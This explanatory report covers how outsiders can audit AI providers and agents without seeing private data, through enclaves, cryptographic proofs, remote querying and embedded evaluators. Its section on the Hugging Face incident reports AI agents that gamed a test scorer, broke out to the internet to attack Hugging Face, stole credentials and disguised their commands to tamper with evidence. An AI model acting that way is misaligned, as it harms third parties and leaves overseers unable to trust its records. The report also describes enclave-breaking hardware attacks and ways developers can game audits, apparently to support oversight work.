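Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, handles some requests from Pixel phones. NCC Group, a security firm Google hired to review the service, concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing user data, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. That finding is useful for assessing the risk from rogue employees, but it doesn't help someone who distrusts the company.

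Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, lets WhatsApp users ask for AI features such as message summaries without showing their messages to Meta. The app checks the server's attestation against a list of approved software that another company keeps. Meta could run an unlisted program unnoticed only with that company's cooperation or through a flaw in the system.

OpenAI presented Private Inference at its DevDay event on 29 September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it processes prompts and responses in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", and that outsiders should be able to verify their security. But OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design when the test began, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026), a Chinese news report. Customers in the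 test may know more, but others have only a description of the goal, with no software log to examine.

| Service | Who uses it | What outsiders can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Owners of Apple devices | That a server runs publicly logged software, and how most of that software works | Apple's chips and its control over its hardware |
| The same system on Google's servers | Some of the same owners | Much the same, once all the protections are in place | Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware, and Google's data centres |
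| Google's Private AI Compute | Owners of some Pixel phones | Mainly a summary of NCC Group's review | Google's chips, its data centres and its intentions |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | WhatsApp users who ask for AI features | That the server's software is on a list outside Meta's control | The chip makers and Meta's data centres |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | A few business customers | Little so far | OpenAI's account of the design |

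The hospital therefore has few options. Apple's and Meta's systems serve people using those companies' own products, so the hospital can't simply move its agent there. It could apply to join OpenAI's test. Google's cloud, which began offering OpenAI's models to selected businesses in October, may become another option. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google plans to add enclave protection to those models. One company would then make the model and another would run the machines, so it would be harder for either to make a secret copy alone.

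### A known program can still be a bad one

Attestation identifies a program but does not establish that it is safe. If the hospital's approved list contained the hash of a program that copies every prompt to a log, the check would pass and the hospital's software would send the letters. Somebody has to read the program and decide that it is safe before adding its hash to the list.

A public log makes this easier because everybody gets the same program, so one researcher who finds a problem can warn everyone else. The log also keeps evidence, so a company that ran a bad version for a week could not later deny it. But Apple promises to publish its software within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant update becomes available if that is sooner. In the worst case, a harmful version could handle private requests for almost three months before outsiders could read it.

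Updates make the approved list hard to maintain. If a provider changes its detector every week to keep up with new attacks, the hospital must approve 52 programs a year. A small hospital would probably have to rely on a trusted reviewer's approvals or let the provider approve its own updates, and the second option would leave it depending on the provider's promise again.

A provider could also load the detector's rules from a separate file, which would let it change them without changing the program or its hash. The hospital would then see a valid attestation even if the provider had changed the rules to detect complaints about itself instead of bioweapons. To prevent this, the attestation has to include a hash of the rules too. The provider could still keep the rules secret by showing them only to a reviewer, who would publish the hash of the approved version.

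Tetali also names the trust boundary as a challenge for such systems. This boundary separates the parts that can see private data from those that can't. A smaller trusted part gives reviewers less code to read, but the provider may want to put a model server, a detector and an alert system inside it, each of which could contain mistakes.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Researchers showed in 2025 that a computer's owner could break the enclave protection on several widely used processors. In two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, they placed a small device between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost less than $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

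The processors encrypted the memory's contents in a way that left patterns the researchers could exploit. In TEE.fail, they recovered the keys that Intel chips use for attestation. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary program look like a genuine enclave. The hospital's software would find the signature valid and send its letters to a machine where anyone could read them. The researchers also used the stolen keys to undermine the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends partly on the main processor.

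Intel and AMD replied that their products don't aim to prevent attacks requiring physical access. This fairly describes how the companies market the technology to many clients. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers and other clients, who don't have physical access to the memory. The cloud company guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if customers caught it tampering.

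The reply helps much less when the operator is the suspect. A provider that wants to read its customers' prompts, or an AI developer that wants to fool a government inspector, owns the machine and can open it whenever it wants. In these cases, an enclave needs physical protection that the operator doesn't control. The parties could put the machine in a neutral building, seal it or watch it with cameras.

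Apple plans for physical attacks on its servers. It photographs their components in high resolution before sealing the servers and activating a tamper switch. An outside observer monitors the checks made when the servers reach the data centre. A single compromised server is also less useful to an attacker because a user's device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and the system that picks the group doesn't know whose request it is.

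Suppose an intruder controls 10 of 10,000 servers, and each request goes to a random group of 20. The chance that the group includes at least one of the intruder's servers is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The intruder could read some people's requests but would have great difficulty getting a particular politician's. If the operator has altered all 10,000 servers, the random choice gives no protection, because every group consists of altered servers.

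Help Net Security reports that, on Google's servers, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for parts that an attacker could use to extract user data. Someone who stole only an Intel key would still lack the other manufacturer's signature. The list of approved machines should also make a key stolen from an unrelated computer useless. These are sensible defenses against the published attacks, but they don't rule out an attack on both manufacturers' hardware at once.

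### Testing a model that nobody may copy

An enclave can also let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing the model or the provider seeing the test, as in the *Attestable Audits* system that Schnabl and colleagues built. The provider and the auditor first check that the enclave runs the program they agreed on, then send it the model and the test in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test on the model, calculates the score and deletes both the model and the test. Its signed result contains the score and hashes of the model, the test and the program.

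The hashes let a customer check later that it is using the audited model. If the hospital's provider also runs its everyday service in an enclave, the attestation can include a hash of the model that is answering. If that hash matches the one in the audit, the hospital knows it is using the model that passed.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design by running common tests on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta has published. Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which can't use a GPU, so the tests ran much more slowly than on normal AI hardware. The GPU results in *OpenPcc* suggest that a newer version that uses GPUs could be much faster, although a frontier model would need many GPUs, all inside the protected area.

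The provider has to inspect the test program as carefully as the auditor inspects the enclave, because a malicious test could output part of the model's weights disguised as a score. A single whole number from 0 to 1,000 can carry only about 10 bits, a tiny fraction of a model of many gigabytes. But auditors often learn more from the model's wrong answers than from its total score. Each example they take out of the enclave reveals some of the test or the model's behaviour, so the two sides have to agree in advance how many examples may leave.

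### What a proof about a model establishes

A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in the chip with trust in mathematics. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides the weights, but the provider can't later swap them for others. The provider can then prove a statement of this form:

There are weights w and a random number r such that C = Commit(w, r) and y = f(w, x).

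Here C is the published commitment, x is the prompt, f is the model's calculation, and y is its response. The random number prevents people from confirming a guess about the weights. Anyone who checks the proof learns that the committed model produces y in response to x, but learns nothing else about the weights w. If the provider had used a cheaper model to answer the hospital, it could not have produced a valid proof.

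The proof protects the provider's weights from the hospital, but it doesn't hide the hospital's letter from the provider, which has to run the model on readable text to make the proof. It therefore serves a different purpose from an enclave.

Secure multi-party computation could protect both the letter and the weights. But *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) explains that the computers involved have to communicate when they multiply the fragments of data they hold, and that the method scales very poorly as more parties join. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word, so generating the hospital's letter would take a long time.

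ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, extends proofs to training. The developer commits to the weights and the training data, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Outsiders can then ask about either, such as whether a photographer's pictures were in the data. The developer gives the answer along with a proof that it calculated it correctly. This keeps the weights and the data secret but reveals the model's structure. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues showed that this worked for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than today's leading language models.

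### Choosing the test by tossing coins

A developer could still cheat by helping to choose an easy test. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in fairness audits, such as checking whether a loan-approval model treats men and women alike. The developer commits to its model, the parties generate the test data by a kind of coin toss, and the developer proves how the committed model performs on that data.

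In a one-digit version of the toss, the developer chooses 7 and the auditor chooses 5, and both commit to their choices before either reveals one. They then add the numbers to get 12 and keep the last digit, 2. As long as at least one of them chose at random, the result is random and neither could have controlled it. A longer random number can select or generate a set of test cases.

The developer must commit to a model before seeing the test data, because otherwise it could build one that behaved well only on those cases. Warhead inspectors take a similar precaution by waiting until the last moment to choose their detectors.

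The audit needs no data from real users, which protects their privacy, and it can finish before the model's release. But a loan model may treat randomly generated applicants fairly and still treat real ones unfairly if the two groups differ. The method can guarantee that nobody manipulated the random selection, but not that the parties agreed on a realistic way to generate applicants.

### Receipts for an audit that comes later

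Sometimes nobody knows what to test until something has gone wrong. If a patient complains in June about a letter from March, the provider could give the auditor a newer, better-behaved model and claim that it wrote the letter. Even an honest auditor with full access would examine the wrong model. Lycklama and colleagues point out that such a mismatch can also happen by accident, when a party supplies a version of its data that no longer matches the original.

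Their system, Arc, prevents it with cryptographic receipts. Training produces a receipt that links the model to its data. When a customer gets an answer, the system extends the receipt to cover the question and answer. The customer keeps the receipt and can ask for an audit months later. The owners of the model and the training data then join a multi-party computation, which checks their secrets against the receipt before calculating anything.

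In the hospital's case, the provider would have to bring back the March model, and the auditor would learn the result of the agreed check without seeing the weights. The provider might stop the calculation to avoid a bad result, so Arc identifies the party that disrupts an audit. It also accepts questions only about answers the system actually gave, so nobody can use invented complaints to extract information about the model.

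Checking receipts can be slow when the secrets are large, and Arc's biggest improvement over earlier work is in this step. Lycklama and colleagues report that their consistency check is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested and uses up to a million times less space. The audit itself still has to run as a multi-party computation, with all the communication that requires.

### What proofs cost

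Proofs are already practical for small models. *AudiFair* took 42 seconds to prove a result for a model of 100 decision trees on 10,000 test cases, and 2 seconds to check the proof. Each tree had at most three levels of yes-or-no splits, and each case had ten features. A bank might well use a model like this to screen loan applications, and producing one proof before each release would add almost no time or expense.

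Language models are far larger. zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was under 200 kilobytes, so it would be easy to store. If the hospital's agent used such a model to write 500 letters a day and each letter took one 15-minute proof, each day's proofs would take 125 hours. The provider would need more than five machines running around the clock to produce them, although the model could write the letters in a small fraction of that time.

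If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for a model 50 times as large would take about 12 hours per letter. Newer methods and chips may reduce this greatly, but proving would have to become thousands of times faster to match the speed of a chatbot's replies.

The hospital doesn't need a proof for every letter, though. It could keep all 500 and each evening pick 40 at random to be proved. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 10% of the letters, the chance that the sample would include none of them is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The 40 proofs would take ten hours at the 2024 speed. The provider couldn't switch models in response to the selection, because the hospital would already have the letters. Random checks could realistically catch a provider that routinely substitutes one model for another, but they would probably miss a substitution in a single letter.

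### A valid proof about a false log

A cryptographic proof guarantees that a calculation was done correctly, but not that its inputs were accurate. Suppose the regulator asks the hospital to prove how many times its agent opened a file outside the permitted set that night. The hospital commits to its log and its list of permitted files, counts the breaches and supplies a zero-knowledge proof of the count. The correct count is one, because the agent opened the salary file.

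| What the hospital puts in | Count | Is the proof valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The full log and the real list | 1 | Yes |
| The log without the three o'clock line | 0 | Yes |
| The full log, and a list with the salary file added | 0 | Yes |
| The full log, with the agent's line under the backup program's name | 0 | Yes |

All four calculations are correct, but the regulator can't tell the true result from the false ones because the proof hides the log and the list. Anyone who could read the log might have noticed a gap at three o'clock or wondered why a letter-writing agent had permission to open salaries. An enclave would have the same weakness.

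The remedy is to fix the inputs before anyone has a reason to change them. The hospital could give the regulator a commitment to the list of permitted files on the day it sets up the agent. For the log, the server could calculate a new hash after each line:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, line n)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so deleting or changing a line alters every later hash. If the server sends the latest hash to the regulator every minute, the hospital has at most a minute to remove the three o'clock line unnoticed. The hashes don't reveal the log as long as each line includes a random number. Without one, somebody could guess a line such as "03:00, agent, salary file", calculate its hash and see whether it matches.

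This protects the log only from the moment the server writes it. If the agent had already taken control of the recorder, or if the hospital had run the agent on a second server with no recorder, the hashes would still match but the count would be wrong. To detect this, the regulator would need evidence that the hospital doesn't control. The provider could supply the number of requests it received from the hospital's account that night, without their content. If the provider had counted 60 requests and the hospital's log held 45, the regulator would know that 15 were missing.

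## How can an outside auditor get answers without getting the data?

Cryptographic proofs and enclaves work best when the parties can agree on the question in advance, but auditors usually have to work out what to ask as they go. An auditor who learns that the hospital's agent opened a salary file will next ask whether it had tried to on earlier nights, and that answer will raise more questions.

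Auditors who need to explore data have traditionally travelled to where it is kept. At the US government's research data centres, for example, researchers leave their electronics outside and analyse sensitive records on a secure computer. An employee later reviews the project, runs the code and sends them the results. This protects the records but requires a guarded building and staff. A company could instead build an interface that answers a fixed list of questions, but auditors could then ask only the questions the company had chosen.

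### Sending the question to the data

The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, free software that lets an auditor send a program to the data and get back only its answer. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the method. At the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The hospital loads its log onto a server it controls, along with a mock log that has the same columns but invented entries.
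2. The auditor downloads the mock log and writes a program that works on it.
3. The auditor sends the program to the hospital and explains what it is for.
4. The hospital reads the program and approves or rejects it.
5. If the hospital approves, the server runs the program on the real log.
6. The auditor downloads the answer and learns nothing else about the log.

A program to count the agent's breaches could be three lines of Python:

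```
opened = log[(log.account == "letter_agent") & (log.action == "open")]
outside = opened[~opened.file.isin(permitted)]
len(outside)
```

The first line finds every file the agent opened, the second keeps those outside the permitted set, and the third counts them. A reviewer at the hospital can see that only a number will leave the server. If the third line were just `outside`, the server would release the log entries themselves, including their times and file names. Such a leak is much easier to spot in three lines of code than in 300.

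The mock log can also mislead the auditor. If the real log spells the account "letter-agent", with a hyphen, the program will run without an error and return zero, and the auditor might report that there were no breaches. A careful auditor would first ask for something easy to check, such as the number of log entries under each account name.

### What the first trials found

The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, internet companies and civil society groups, sponsored an early trial of PySyft. The coalition formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019, and it wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms steer people towards extremist content. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports that four outside researchers queried records at the video site Dailymotion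 and at LinkedIn. The first gathered basic statistics for the others to build on. The companies limited how much the answers could reveal about any one person, and PySyft enforced that limit with differential privacy.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a study of Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm. The company's data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. Outside researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and they sent their code with an explanation. Dailymotion allowed the code to run, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The result does not show whether the algorithm promoted extremist videos, which was the reason for the project.

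Beers and Toner say the method avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. They don't report how long Dailymotion took to approve the code, so it is hard to judge how much time the method saved. The case study also concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. Two willing companies are thin evidence for that, and the case study acknowledges on the same page that PySyft was not yet ready for trials on private data without OpenMined's help.

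In a later trial, the auditor also had data to keep private. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, supplied biology questions, and Anthropic supplied a model. Both went into a secure enclave, which would run only code that both sides had approved. Anthropic could read the code that fed questions to the model, but not the questions themselves. Once everything was in place, the test took under two hours.

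Nothing in the trial was secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the questions came from a public collection, so the trial revealed nothing about the dangers of Anthropic's own models. It showed that a government body and an AI company could agree on a test and share control over it. Beers and Toner expect that using the method on the largest models will take significant engineering work. The two hours exclude the time the parties spent negotiating and setting up.

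### When the owner approves the questions and supplies the data

In every PySyft deployment that Beers and Toner describe, the owner of the data or model could refuse any question. Suppose an auditor sends the hospital 20 questions, and the answers to four of them would reveal a fault. If the hospital refuses three of those four, the auditor gets 17 answers, and only one reveals a fault. The fault rate then appears to be about 6% instead of 20%, even though every answer is correct.

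Publishing the refusals would partly fix this. If the auditor's report lists all 20 questions and the hospital's reasons for rejecting three of them, readers can judge whether it rejected them to protect its patients or itself.

A neutral approver would solve more of the problem. The approver would decide only whether an answer could expose private information, and the hospital could object but not refuse. OpenMined doubts that such people are easy to find. In its example, an audit combines data from a hospital and a bank, and anyone who understands both industries well enough to protect the data probably works in one of them and has a conflict of interest. OpenMined proposes putting the data in an enclave where each owner keeps a veto. No third party has to be trusted with the data, but the owners can still refuse awkward questions. For a single hospital's log, a suitable approver should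 be easier to find, such as a data protection specialist from another hospital.

The other weakness is that the owner supplies the data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should at least be able to question an AI system themselves, because they can then be sure that the system produced the answers, while other kinds of access give less conclusive evidence. But testing the hospital's agent today would not establish what it did on the night in question, so the auditor still needs the log.

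Two precautions would make it harder for the hospital to supply a doctored log. The hospital could commit to the log cryptographically before it sees the first question, so that it could not delete entries in response. The auditor could also plant test records to catch deletions made before the commitment. A doctor who had agreed to help could have the agent open five decoy files outside its permitted set on different nights. If someone at the hospital had deleted half of the entries that showed a breach, the chance that all five decoy entries survived would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

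The decoys work only if the hospital can't tell them from real breaches. The auditor must also wait for the commitment before asking about them, because asking would reveal which entries are decoys. An auditor could also test a provider this way, by holding a few dozen conversations through ordinary accounts and later checking that a query over the provider's records counts them all.

### Hiding the test from the developer

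An auditor who sends code to the owner for approval reveals what the audit is looking for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, consider this a serious flaw in remote querying and in most other proposals for private audits, which protect the developer's secrets but not the auditor's. They describe the situation with sets. P is what a party wants to keep private, and R is what it requires from the other party. M stands for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The two have a mutual privacy problem when both of these hold:

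P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The owner and the evaluator each want to hide something that the other has reason to see. An evaluator may need details of how the owner trained the model, which are trade secrets. The owner doesn't strictly need the evaluator's test questions, but it wants to be sure that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and keeping the owner's secrets safe. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluation, which would reveal the questions.

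Test questions can leak into training and inflate the model's score. Bucknall and colleagues argue that auditors may need to hide their methods and measures as well as their questions. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the US emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and turned the emission controls down outside the test. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, because it runs the system itself and usually knows when tests take place.

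A developer can sometimes game an audit just by knowing what the auditor will measure. For example, if it learns that the auditor will check what share of real attacks its misuse detector catches, it can make the detector flag everything. The detector will then catch 100% of attacks but be useless, because it flags legitimate activity too.

There are two main objections to secret tests. One is that outsiders need to see an auditor's methods to judge whether they are any good. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could examine auditors' methods on the public's behalf. The other is that secrecy makes it harder for developers to help the auditor. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues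 reply that the developer can tell the auditor more about the model without seeing the tests.

An audit needs less secrecy when the audited party can no longer change what is being audited. Once the hospital has committed to its log, it gains little from reading the auditor's program, because it can't alter last month's entries in response. A developer, however, should never see the test questions, because it could train its next model on them. Remote querying with an approver therefore suits audits of past conduct much better than tests of a model's abilities.

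### How much the form of the data matters

Owners who won't share full records often offer a substitute, such as totals, a small sample or artificial data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how far these substitutes mislead an auditor checking whether a model treats two racial groups alike.

The researchers trained models on two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for the audit and repeated the exercise with 100 random splits. They also made versions with a large racial gap to see whether auditors would notice it.

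The simulated auditors had one of three kinds of access. Some got only totals for each group, such as how many people the model had wrongly predicted would reoffend, with noise added for differential privacy. Others got individual records with the model's predictions, or could run the model on the records. The rest got individual records without predictions and had to build their own copy of the model.

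The table gives the share of estimates that fell within the range from an audit with complete data. The rows for individual records cover auditors who could get the model's predictions. A smaller ε means more noise.

| What the auditor had | Estimates within the full audit's range |
|---|---|
| Totals from the whole audit set, ε = 0.5 | 100% |
| Totals from 5,000 people, ε = 0.05 | 6% to 45% |
| Individual records for 30% of the audit set | 64% to 72% |
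| Individual records, with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49% to 95% |
| Artificial records | 8% at most |

An estimate outside the range can still point in the right direction, and Zaccour and colleagues judge that noisy totals would rarely lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. Small samples were more likely to mislead. In one case, the parole model disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points, but in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500, it appeared to disadvantage white people instead.

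Artificial records did worst. They made every real gap between groups look smaller, and the records from one of the four programs that generated them always made the groups look equal. In remote querying, the auditor writes code on mock data, which is safe for checking that a program runs but not for drawing conclusions.

Totals failed in a different way, because an auditor could use them to detect a gap accurately but not to explain it, and could compare only the groups the owner had chosen to count. For the hospital, totals by ward might show that the agent strays most often in psychiatry, but not whether the cause was longer records, a badly written instruction or one doctor's requests. Even so, totals can be enough to hold someone to account. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only totals when it examined a tax office system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits, and its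 analysis was later used as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

Auditors who built their own copy of the model did about as well as auditors who were given its predictions, provided they had more data (about 2.6 times as much for the parole records). They also had to know what type of model it was and how its makers had set it up, and few owners who refuse to share predictions are likely to reveal those details.

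These were simulations of yes-or-no predictions with honest data, so the figures don't carry over directly to agents or chatbots. But the study does show that an owner can have an incentive to provide poor data. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor has to overturn a starting presumption. If the presumption is that the owner has done nothing wrong, a small or noisy sample helps the owner because it is less likely to prove a fault. The parties could remove this incentive by agreeing that an owner who limits the data has to prove its own compliance.

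*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary for general readers by the same researchers, recommends combining public totals with remote analysis and controlled access to real, complete records. Remote querying fits this recommendation well because the auditor's code can run on every individual record without the auditor seeing any of them.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

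Auditors sometimes get the raw records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They found a route to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

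OpenAI then let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, work at its offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could and couldn't see.

| Record | What the investigators got | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The message board the agents had set up | About 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files | Messages the agents sent in other ways |
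| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300, unredacted by OpenAI's account | Exact times for most actions, and some parts lost when an agent's workspace reset |
| The model behind most of the attack | Its transcripts | Any chance to test it |
| OpenAI's systems | Datasets that OpenAI prepared, some at their request | Direct access |
| OpenAI's staff | Long conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's own report before publication |

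OpenAI supplied all the data, so the investigators had the same problem as the hospital's auditor. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a much simpler search.

The investigators then checked one set of records against the other by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to test whether a log is complete, and the hospital's auditor could do something similar by matching entries in the agent's log with those in the patient-records system. The check can't detect an omission that affects both sets of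 records.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had disguised some of their commands as others. METR found only small, obvious cases, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. By 19 July, agents also had enough control over the system that held the message board to edit it relatively easily, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the following day. That copy is therefore weaker evidence than a log the agents could not have edited.

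Even with complete records, six days would not have been enough to read them, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

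### What OpenAI kept back

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation. The investigators could answer the main ones with some confidence. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model.

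METR's investigators could not look into how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI's own report covers some of this. For instance, OpenAI discloses that staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board on 27 June, and that the staff on call advised against stopping the test because they saw no need. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that. It also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR's investigation did not extend to confirming OpenAI's report or judging its response.

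OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR says in its opening statement that nothing else important to its conclusions is missing.

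That statement is useful because it tells readers that the redactions did not hide a different conclusion, but its value depends on METR's independence. METR took no payment for the work, but it needs good relations with AI companies to get access. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

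### Test logs and customer traffic

OpenAI could show outsiders 1,300 unredacted transcripts because they came from internal tests. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The company was mainly protecting its own trade secrets, and it could decide which of them to share.

Even these logs contained other people's information. The agents had found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, so an investigator who reads the logs may well see some of that material.

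If the hospital's agent had joined such an attack, its transcripts would be full of patients' letters. OpenAI could not waive the patients' privacy, and under zero data retention it might have no transcripts to share. The hospital would hold the best records. Its auditor would probably have to start with remote queries that count the agent's connections to outside addresses, and only the few sessions that stood out would justify letting a person read the text.

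That approach would miss things. METR learned why the agents attacked Hugging Face by reading their reasoning, and found some of its own AI agents' errors by going back to the transcripts. A remote auditor who receives only counts is less likely to notice that a program has misinterpreted the data. Investigators of customer traffic therefore need more time than METR had, and a way to get permission to look more closely at particular sessions.

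### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company can ask a colleague about a surprising answer, which an auditor who sends code to a server can't do.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which draws on Reuters, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing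 what was removed. METR had much less freedom in the Hugging Face investigation.

Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. METR has the highest, and other evaluators get less. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

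Press reports differ on METR's access to customer data. According to NDTV, customer data is off limits, along with legally privileged information and the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data among the things Anthropic can redact from METR's publications, which could mean that METR sees some of it. Both may be true if METR has no right to look at customer data but might come across it in internal documents. NDTV's version is more specific, and it fits Anthropic's practice of blocking even its own staff from reading stored conversations by default, so employee-level access probably wouldn't include them.

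OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't provide employee-level access. OpenAI says the agreements are a first phase and fulfill a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Mowshowitz suspects OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge, though he hopes this phase will lead to employee-level access.

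Keeping evaluators away from customer data protects people such as a hospital's patients, but it also limits what the evaluators can check. METR can examine how Anthropic designs its misuse detectors and read its internal reports on them. Without access to real traffic, it can't confirm how many attacks the detectors miss or whether an employee has read conversations without permission. It could test the detectors with staged attacks and look for unauthorized reading in access logs that leave out the conversation text.

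Remote queries could cover some of what remains. METR also took part in Anthropic's pilot, in which outside researchers received only group descriptions and totals. An evaluator inside the company could ask similar questions and also inspect the program that answers them. But the pilot left out business customers, so questions about the hospital's letters would still need the hospital's agreement.

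## What rules bind the monitor, and who checks it?

Anthropic keeps customer data away from METR under an agreement that the two organisations could change next year. Legal duties are harder to change. Some require a company to keep records or report what it finds, and others limit what anyone who sees personal data may do with it.

### What EU law asks of a monitor

The GDPR applies to a monitor as well as to the system it watches. Its purpose limitation principle requires an organisation to state why it is collecting personal data and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. If the hospital were in the EU and kept its agent's log to catch security breaches, it couldn't simply reuse the log to rank doctors by how many letters they produce. The minimisation principle limits an organisation to the data it needs for its stated purpose, so a hospital that can settle a question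 by counting opened files shouldn't begin by reading letters.

Proportionality means weighing the benefit of monitoring against the intrusion. For example, a company that justifies monitoring by its "legitimate interests" under the GDPR must show that the monitoring is necessary and that the interests of the people it monitors don't outweigh its own. Monitoring letters about illness needs a further justification, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

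None of this bans monitoring. The GDPR sets no fixed number of days for keeping a log, so the hospital has to justify whatever period it picks. If nearly all its investigations began within ten days of an incident, it would struggle to explain why it kept every letter for a year. Cen and Alur point out that EU regulators must also respect necessity and proportionality when they handle personal data.

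The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, to be able to log events automatically. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as privacy law, provides otherwise. For most of these systems, the logs must help people spot risks and follow how the system is working, but they need not contain the full text of every exchange. Logs for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical traits must also identify the people who checked each match.

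The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that only drafts letters is probably not high-risk, so the hospital may never be subject to these duties.

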